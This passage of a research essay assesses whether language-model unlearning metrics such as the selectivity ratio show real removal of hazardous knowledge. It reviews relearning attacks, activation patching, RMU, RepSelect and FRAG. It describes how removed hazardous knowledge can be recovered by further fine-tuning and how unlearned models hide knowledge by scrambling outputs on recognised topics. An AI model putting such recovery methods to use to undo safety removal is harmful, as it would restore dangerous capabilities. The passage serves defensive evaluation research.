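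A small-scale trial can give a rough idea of what removal looks like. An evaluator could train several small language models on Wikipedia with the biology articles and several without them, then measure how far apart the two groups are on biology, medicine and history. If leaving out the articles gave a ratio of 3, a ratio of 12 from an unlearning method on the same small model would be a reason to check for overshooting. The figure might not carry over to a much larger model.

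## Does a high ratio show that the knowledge is gone?

No. The ratio measures how far the representations moved, and a representation can move a long way without losing any information.

Suppose a language model represents each question about an author in the forget set with two numbers, (1, 0) if the author comes from Paris and (−1, 0) if the author comes from Rome. An edit adds (0, 60) to all these representations and shifts the retain set's representations by only 0.05. The forget shift is 60, so the ratio is 1,200. Adding (0, 600) instead would raise the ratio to 12,000. A developer can make the ratio as large as they like this way, but the first number still gives every author's home city.

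The same is true of any invertible map, meaning any change that someone could reverse exactly. Let $g$ be such a map, with $h'(x) = g(h(x))$ for every forget text $x$, and let $T$ be the part of the original model above the edited layer. Then

$$T\big(g^{-1}(h'(x))\big) = T(h(x)).$$

Reversing the map and running the original upper layers gives exactly the original model's answers. The mutual information $I(Y;H)$ measures how much information a representation $H$ contains about a fact $Y$, such as the home city. An invertible map $g$ leaves this quantity unchanged, so $I(Y; g(H)) = I(Y; H)$.

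An invertible map can even pass the usual tests of unlearning. Rotating the two representations by a quarter turn puts them at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Each has moved by about 1.41, so with the same retain shift the ratio is 28. If the later layers use only the first number, they now receive 0 for every author, and forget accuracy falls to chance. Retain accuracy holds, but the second number still identifies every author's home city. A rotation can't move a vector by more than twice its length, but the ratio has no upper limit because the retain shift can be arbitrarily close to zero.

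Choosing another distance doesn't solve the problem. CKA is unchanged by both of these edits, but it changes under other invertible maps, such as stretching one coordinate. The layer-wise selectivity score in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* would handle the first edit better. Moving the forget questions far from the retain questions makes the two sets easier to separate, so the edit would not count as forgetting. But the score depends on whether a classifier can pick out the forget questions, and that doesn't show whether the answers to them survive.

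The argument has some limits in real networks. Most language models rescale each vector before the next computation, so after an edit of (0, 60) the first number would be a sixtieth of the vector's length. If rounding errors in later layers were larger than that, the information would be lost in practice, but the ratio doesn't show whether this has happened.

### A high ratio is what RMU trains for

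RMU's loss reaches its minimum when every forget token's activation at the trained layer has moved to the fixed target $c\mathbf{u}$ and no retain token's activation has moved, so the ratio at that layer is infinite. A high ratio there partly confirms that training worked as specified.

A developer could even put a lower limit on the ratio without measuring it. Let $A$ be the root-mean-square distance from the original forget activations to the target. If the evaluator compares the models token by token on the training texts and uses root-mean-square shifts, the triangle inequality gives

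$$S \ge \frac{A - \sqrt{\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}}}{\sqrt{\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}}}.$$

For example, if $A$ is 7, the final forget loss is 1 and the final retain loss is 0.01, the ratio must be at least 60. The weight on the retain loss also helps keep the denominator small. Li and colleagues used a weight of 1,200 for Zephyr-7B, so a retain loss of 0.01 adds 12 to the total loss, while leaving the forget activations where they started would add 49.

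Measuring the ratio on new texts, or at later layers, is more informative because the loss doesn't apply there directly. A high ratio on new virology papers would show that the effect of training extends beyond the papers in the forget set, but it wouldn't show what the moved vectors contain.

If RMU reached its minimum exactly, all forget tokens would have the same vector at that layer, which would erase the information there. But training stops short of the minimum, and the map from old activations to new ones can still be invertible when the loss is very small. For example, if the new activation is $c\mathbf{u} + 0.01h$, where $c\mathbf{u}$ is the target and $h$ is the original activation with length 3, the forget loss is only 0.0009, but subtracting the target and multiplying by 100 recovers $h$. RMU also changed weights only in layers 5 to 7 of Zephyr-7B, so anything the later layers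 store in their weights is still there.

### Recognising the topic

A high ratio does not show that the knowledge is gone. To change its output on forget texts but not on retain texts, an edited model has to respond to some difference between them, and the most obvious difference is the topic. The model could detect that a prompt is about hazardous biology and scramble its output, while the facts remain in its weights. The ratio would be high because only forget texts trigger the scrambling.

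Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, found behaviour that fits this description. They put the same questions to Yi-34B and to a version of it that had undergone RMU. The unlearned version correctly and clearly answered a question about clustering algorithms, but its reply to a question about a plague attack was a string of fragments that ended by repeating the word "Answer". They then used GPT-2 to score how predictable the replies were to 3,000 WMDP questions and 3,000 MMLU questions. Unlearning clearly changed the scores for the WMDP questions but not for the MMLU questions.

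A model that had never learned any hazardous virology would probably give wrong answers in ordinary sentences. The unlearned model's gibberish suggests that it learned to treat the topic as special during unlearning.

Chen, Pal and colleagues also tested whether an unlearned model's outputs reveal which prompts belong to the forget domain, using statistics such as the entropy of the next-token predictions, which measures how uncertain the model is. They built one profile of forget prompts and another of other prompts from a single NPO-unlearned model, then applied both to other models, including RMU-unlearned ones. They correctly classified more than 70% of prompts in an equal mix of the two kinds. Some of this accuracy may come from ordinary differences between biology questions and general ones, but the profiles did work on other models, including those unlearned with a quite different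 method.

A model can recognise a topic without knowing the answers to questions about it. A retrained model would also represent virology differently from algebra, and a model could scramble its replies to questions it couldn't have answered anyway. A distinctive pattern on forget inputs can therefore appear whether the knowledge has been completely removed or not removed at all.

In the paper's main experiment, Chen, Pal and colleagues trained classifiers to tell RMU-unlearned models from the originals. The classifier was right only 54% of the time when given Zephyr-7B's written replies to MMLU questions, hardly better than guessing. It was almost always right when given the activations just before the output, even on MMLU questions. So the retain shift, which is the ratio's denominator, can be too small to affect what the model writes and still be consistent enough to detect nearly every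 time.

### Does the knowledge come back?

A relearning test trains an unlearned model a little further and measures how quickly the removed knowledge returns. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, combined such tests with measurements of the models' representations. They made Yi-6B unlearn research abstracts and computer code, using six methods based on gradient ascent, NPO or random labels. Some models received one deletion request and others up to 100 in a row.

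After a single request, the models lost little forget accuracy, and relearning brought it back nearly to its original level. At the highest of three learning rates for unlearning, gradient ascent lowered forget accuracy from 78.9% to 60.3%, and relearning restored it to 76.9%. NPO lowered it only to 75.2%, so its recovery to 77.0% is little evidence of whether NPO's forgetting lasts.

The results after 100 requests are more revealing. The table gives percent accuracy on the forget and retain sets. The high learning rate is ten times the low one.

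| Method and learning rate | Unlearned: forget | Unlearned: retain | Relearned: forget | Relearned: retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.9 | 65.5 | – | – |
| Gradient ascent, low | 16.8 | 14.4 | 80.8 | 65.2 |
| Gradient ascent, high | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Random labels, low | 0.4 | 0.7 | 80.5 | 65.3 |
| Random labels, high | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| NPO, low | 78.3 | 64.1 | 81.2 | 65.4 |
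| NPO, high | 37.8 | 37.9 | 57.0 | 45.6 |

Unlearning with random labels reduced forget accuracy to almost nothing at both learning rates. Relearning brought it back to slightly above the original level after low-rate unlearning, but it barely recovered after high-rate unlearning. Accuracy right after unlearning did not predict this difference.

Xu and colleagues compared each model's representations with the original's, using CKA and the angle between the main directions of variation at each layer. In models that regained the knowledge, the representations had mostly stayed close to the original's or returned to them during relearning. In models that didn't, the deeper layers had changed a great deal and did not change back.

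But those larger changes also appeared on retain data and on unrelated text. In the irreversible cases the whole model had broken, which would give a selectivity ratio nearer to 1 than to 12. Xu and colleagues reserve the term "irreversible forgetting" for damage confined to the forget set, and none of their results for Yi-6B fits that definition. In these experiments, permanent loss accompanied large changes across many layers and all kinds of text. Xu and colleagues did not calculate selectivity ratios, so this comparison is only approximate.

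Relearning tests also need a control, because a model may simply learn the forget data for the first time if the further training includes it. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) therefore ran the same tests on a retrained model in *Distance Is Not Enough*. They used TOFU and measured extraction strength, which is higher when a model can complete an answer from a shorter opening. After further training on forget data, the retrained 1-billion-parameter Llama model rose only from 0.064 to 0.081, while the RMU-unlearned one rose from 0.105 to 0.420. Both models had the same chance to learn the facts afresh from this training, so most of the RMU model's recovery must have come from something left in it.

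### Reading what is left

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, looked for traces of the knowledge without retraining the unlearned model. They trained one simple classifier on the original model's final-layer representations of TOFU questions and another on the unlearned model's. Each classifier predicted whether a question belonged to the forget set, with a penalty whenever the two disagreed. They define residual knowledge as the information about membership that both classifiers could extract, measured in bits. One bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers.

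For Llama 8B, residual knowledge was 0.41 bits after gradient ascent, 0.26 after NPO, 0.08 after RMU and 0.002 in the retrained model. RMU also left the least residual knowledge of the five methods on the other two models tested. This is the best evidence here for a method that trains for a high ratio.

Residual knowledge also correlated with the success of attacks that used further training to recover knowledge, at 0.60 to 0.71 across the three model families. A standard membership inference attack, which uses only the model's outputs, had correlations of 0.39 to 0.51.

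The exact values warrant caution. Goel and colleagues divide the information in the original model's representations into a part that unlearning removed and a part that remains. The two parts should have the same total for every method, since every method starts from the same model. For Llama, the total ranges from 0.63 bits for gradient ascent to 0.89 bits for RMU, so some of the differences between methods must come from estimation error.

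The near-zero value for the retrained model is also a little surprising. That model trained on the other authors but never on the forgotten ones, so it could easily have represented familiar and unfamiliar names differently. If it had, membership would have been easy to predict even after perfect removal.

More importantly, the classifiers predict only whether an author is on the deletion list, which doesn't reveal facts such as the author's birthplace. Predicting membership would reveal even less about the content of hazardous virology, because any competent model can tell virology from other subjects.

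### Patching one model into another

Activation patching tests more directly whether the knowledge remains. An evaluator runs two models on the same text, copies the representations from one into the other at a chosen layer, and checks whether the second model can still produce the answer.

*Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) was an early application of patching to unlearning. It combined patching with restoring some of the original parameters, and tested ten well-known concepts in each of two models, LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B. According to a later summary by Lee, Kim and Jo, it found that unlearning had changed how strongly the final layers draw on stored information but had left that information intact.

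Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, turned the approach into a score. They first copy the retrained model's representations into the original model at layer $\ell$ and measure how much the average log probability of the correct answer's tokens falls. This fall, $\Delta^{\text{ret}}_\ell$, shows how much the original model depends at that layer on something the retrained model lacks. They then do the same with the unlearned model to get $\Delta^{\text{unl}}_\ell$. The Unlearning Depth Score is

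$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_\ell \Delta^{\text{ret}}_\ell \cdot \text{clip}\left(\Delta^{\text{unl}}_\ell / \Delta^{\text{ret}}_\ell,\, 0,\, 1\right)}{\sum_\ell \Delta^{\text{ret}}_\ell},$$

where "clip" raises negative values to 0 and lowers values above 1 to 1. The sum includes only layers where $\Delta^{\text{ret}}_\ell$ is above 0.05. A score of 0 means that the original model can still use the unlearned model's representations to answer, and a score of 1 means that they are as little help as the retrained model's.

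One of Lee and colleagues' examples resembles the rotation at the start of this section. The model had learned to say "I don't know" instead of giving facts about the forgotten authors, in this case the genre "historical fiction". They first applied the logit lens, which passes a middle layer's representation straight to the model's fixed output step. By this measure, layers 7 to 13 had lost the answer completely, and the overall erasure score was 0.801. Patching gave an overall score of only 0.209. At layer 13, the retrained model's representations lowered the log probability of the answer by 1.299, while the unlearned model's lowered it by only 0.299. The unlearned model still held the answer in a form that the original model's remaining layers could use but the fixed output step couldn't.

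To check the score, Lee and colleagues trained 30 small Llama models with the forget data and 30 without it. For each of 20 measures, they calculated how often it would correctly rank a random pair of models, one from each group. UDS was correct for 97.1% of pairs, the best measure based on outputs alone for 94.7%, and CKA with the retrained model for 64.8%. Guessing would give 50%. The CKA result shows how poorly a general measure of representational similarity can indicate whether a model knows something, although this CKA is not a selectivity ratio.

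The table shows the UDS results alongside those of Goel and colleagues. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on retain data, and SimNPO is a simpler version of NPO that doesn't use the original model as a reference.

| Method | Residual knowledge in bits, Llama 8B (lower is better) | UDS, Llama 1B (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.32 | 0.515 |
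| NPO | 0.26 | 0.619 |
| SimNPO | 0.14 | 0.739 |
| RMU | 0.08 | 0.667 |
| Retrained model | 0.002 | 1 by definition |

The two tests rank three of the four methods in the same order, but RMU comes first in one and second in the other. The models differ in size and each group chose its own settings, so this disagreement may have several causes. Lee and colleagues suggest 0.77 as the boundary between models that have the knowledge and models that don't, and all four methods fall below it.

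A low UDS is stronger evidence than a high one, because if the original model can answer from the unlearned model's representations, they must contain the answer. If it can't, the information may be gone, or it may be in a form that the original layers can't use. In the two-number example, a quarter turn would give a UDS of 1 if the later layers used only the first number. RMU's very large activations might also disrupt the original model, regardless of what they contain. Capping UDS at 1 also hides over-adjustment, which Yong and colleagues found on the forget images for UNSIR and Amnesiac.

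UDS can be useful even without a retrained model. Across 150 unlearned models, Lee and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.994 between the full score and the average fall from the second step alone. A developer could therefore use that average to compare methods for removing hazardous knowledge, although it would not have a fixed scale from 0 to 1.

A selectivity ratio averaged over the forget set could also hide facts that survive, because scores can vary widely between types of question. One model trained to say "I don't know" scored 0.624 on yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 on every other type, including questions about names and titles.

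### Does selectivity make removal last?

Even if a high ratio doesn't prove that knowledge has gone, it could still predict that the knowledge will be hard to bring back. Two recent papers argue that selective edits last longer, though neither measures selectivity with the ratio. (The feature score in *Neuralyzing the Trace* doesn't settle the matter, because that paper relates it to the trade-off between forgetting and retention at the time of the edit.)

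In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi argue that unlearning is easy to reverse when it edits directions that forget and retain texts share. They examined the 50 directions in which activations on the forget texts vary most. In Llama-3.1-8B, these directions also account for 36.4% of the variance on retain texts, and they correspond to common English words and broad terms such as "virus". When the researchers trained a model further on forget data, about 34% of the weight change in the directions they analysed fell within these 50. The share was 33 to 41% for the weight changes made by existing unlearning methods, so relearning acts largely where those methods made their edits. It was about 6% for RepSelect, which suppresses these directions before each update.

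Sondej and colleagues compared RepSelect with NPO, RMU and three other methods on three models and five datasets, which covered hazardous biology, cybersecurity, facts about real people, animal abuse and sycophancy. They stopped each method once the model's predictions on Wikipedia text had changed by a fixed small amount. After relearning, they measured how far the probability of the unwanted answers was still below the original model's. In all 15 combinations of model and dataset, this remaining reduction was 4 to 40 times as large for RepSelect as for the best competitor, with a median of 10.

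The strength of this evidence for durability depends on the dataset. For hazardous biology in Llama, NPO and RMU had barely reduced the answer probability before relearning, because they reached the limit on disruption too soon. RepSelect reduced it much further, to 0.017, and relearning raised it to only 0.033. But NPO had produced little forgetting for relearning to reverse, so the comparison mainly shows that RepSelect can produce more forgetting for the same disruption.

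The animal abuse data gives a fairer comparison of durability, because the competing methods matched RepSelect before relearning. They then lost all their progress, while RepSelect kept a reduction of about 13% in the probability of each token. That effect is modest, and the multiple looks large partly because the competitors' remaining reductions were close to zero. Sondej and colleagues point out that 13% per token compounds, leaving a 50-token answer with about 0.1% of its original probability. But this applies to one exact wording, and a model could give a harmful answer in many other ways.

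*Distance Is Not Enough* examines how selectively unlearning changes the weights. Earlier researchers had proposed that knowledge is harder to recover when unlearning moves the weights further from their original values. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues object that random damage also moves the weights a long way. Their alternative, the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG), depends on which weights changed.

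In a layer with weights $W_{ij}$, let $x^f_j$ and $x^r_j$ be the typical size of input $j$ on forget and retain texts. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, each weight gets two importance scores:

$$\mathcal{F}_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x^f_j}{x^r_j}, \qquad \mathcal{R}_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x^r_j}{x^f_j}.$$

If $D$ contains the squared change in each weight, then

$$\text{FRAG} = \cos(\mathcal{F}, D) - \cos(\mathcal{R}, D).$$

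Suppose a layer has two weights of equal size. The first weight's input is four times as large on forget texts as on retain texts, and the second weight's input is four times as large on retain texts as on forget texts. Changing only the first weight by 1 gives a FRAG of 0.94. Changing both weights by 10 gives a FRAG of 0, even though the weights move 14 times as far.

This should matter because further training updates each weight in proportion to the size of its input. If an input is close to zero on retain texts, training on retain texts will barely change its weights, so an edit to them should survive. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that this argument is weaker when the further training includes forget data, which makes those inputs active again.

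They also built a pruning method, Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP), which zeroes weights that matter much more for forget texts than for retain texts. The table shows extraction strength for the 1-billion-parameter Llama on TOFU before and after relearning, averaged over three kinds of relearning data. Selective pruning is Pochinkov and Schoots's method.

| Method | Before | After | Rise | Weight distance | FRAG |
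|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.064 | 0.072 | 0.008 | – | – |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.279 | 0.193 | 0.875 | 0.002 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.248 | 0.122 | 0.748 | 0.000 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.525 | 0.420 | 0.769 | 0.004 |
| Selective pruning | 0.124 | 0.203 | 0.079 | 120.6 | 0.393 |
| FRP, without retain penalty | 0.055 | 0.085 | 0.029 | 111.5 | 3.159 |
| FRP, with retain penalty | 0.099 | 0.157 | 0.058 | 81.4 | 3.020 |

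The FRAG values must be on a different scale from the formula, because the difference between these two cosines can't exceed 1. Their order is still meaningful. Selective pruning moved the weights furthest, but both versions of FRP had higher FRAG values and recovered less.

Across 30 models from five methods, the rank correlation with the rise in extraction strength was −0.78 for FRAG and −0.36 for weight distance. Without the FRP models, which might have biased the comparison in FRAG's favour, the correlations were −0.74 for FRAG and −0.10 for weight distance. FRAG is much less useful for comparing methods that change nearly all the weights a little. For example, RMU has a higher FRAG than NPO in the table, but its extraction strength rose more than three times as much.

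FRP's unlearning is durable, but it also lowers the model's general performance. Without the retain penalty, FRP left general utility on TOFU at 0.384, against 0.596 for the retrained model. With the penalty, utility was 0.494, close to NPO's 0.487, and the rise after relearning was about half of NPO's. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, with a larger Qwen model, FRP lowered accuracy from 58.3% to 42.9%, and further training on retain data didn't restore it. But MMLU accuracy also fell, from 78.8% to 66.8%.

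### Do the two accounts conflict?

FRAG and RepSelect both find that where an edit is made matters more than how large it is, and that a durable edit should avoid changing what the retain texts use. They appear to disagree about where to make the edit. FRAG favours weights whose inputs are much larger on forget texts than on retain texts, whereas RepSelect avoids the directions with the highest ratio of forget variance to retain variance, because retain texts also vary a lot along them.

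The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because one paper examines single inputs and the other directions that combine many inputs. An input can be almost inactive on retain texts even if none of the 50 main directions is. The papers also use different tests. *RepSelect* leaves out TOFU because facts added by fine-tuning may make removal look more durable than it is, while most of the evidence for FRAG comes from TOFU. Neither paper compares RepSelect with FRP.

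Neither kind of selectivity is the same as the measured ratio, and a small calculation shows how far apart they can be. If an edit changes a layer's weights by $\Delta W$, a text with input $a$ moves by $\Delta W a$ at that layer's output. Suppose the edit responds to only one input direction, $v$. With root-mean-square shifts, the ratio is then

$$S = \sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}_{F}[(v\cdot a)^2]}{\mathbb{E}_{R}[(v\cdot a)^2]}}.$$

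The size of the edit cancels out of the selectivity ratio. If the average activations are near zero, the variances that Sondej and colleagues measured give a ratio of about 2 for the directions that RepSelect avoids and about 1.2 for the least variable ones. An edit along the least variable directions, which Sondej and colleagues expect to last longer, would therefore have the lower ratio. The ratio would be high for the weights that FRP removes, because their inputs are much larger on forget texts. These figures apply only at the edited layer and to edits in a single direction. A real update combines many directions, and later layers change the shifts again.

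Testing whether the ratio predicts durability would require measuring it on a varied set of unlearned models and running relearning tests on the same models. The closest evidence so far combines two separate experiments. At the last block of a small Qwen model, Kaleem's drift ratio was more than twice as high for RMU as for ordinary NPO. In relearning tests by Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, Llama models unlearned with RMU recovered more than those unlearned with NPO, with rises of 0.420 against 0.122 on the smaller model and 0.284 against 0.106 on the larger. If the drift ratios on Llama followed the same pattern as on Qwen, the method with the higher ratio was easier to reverse.
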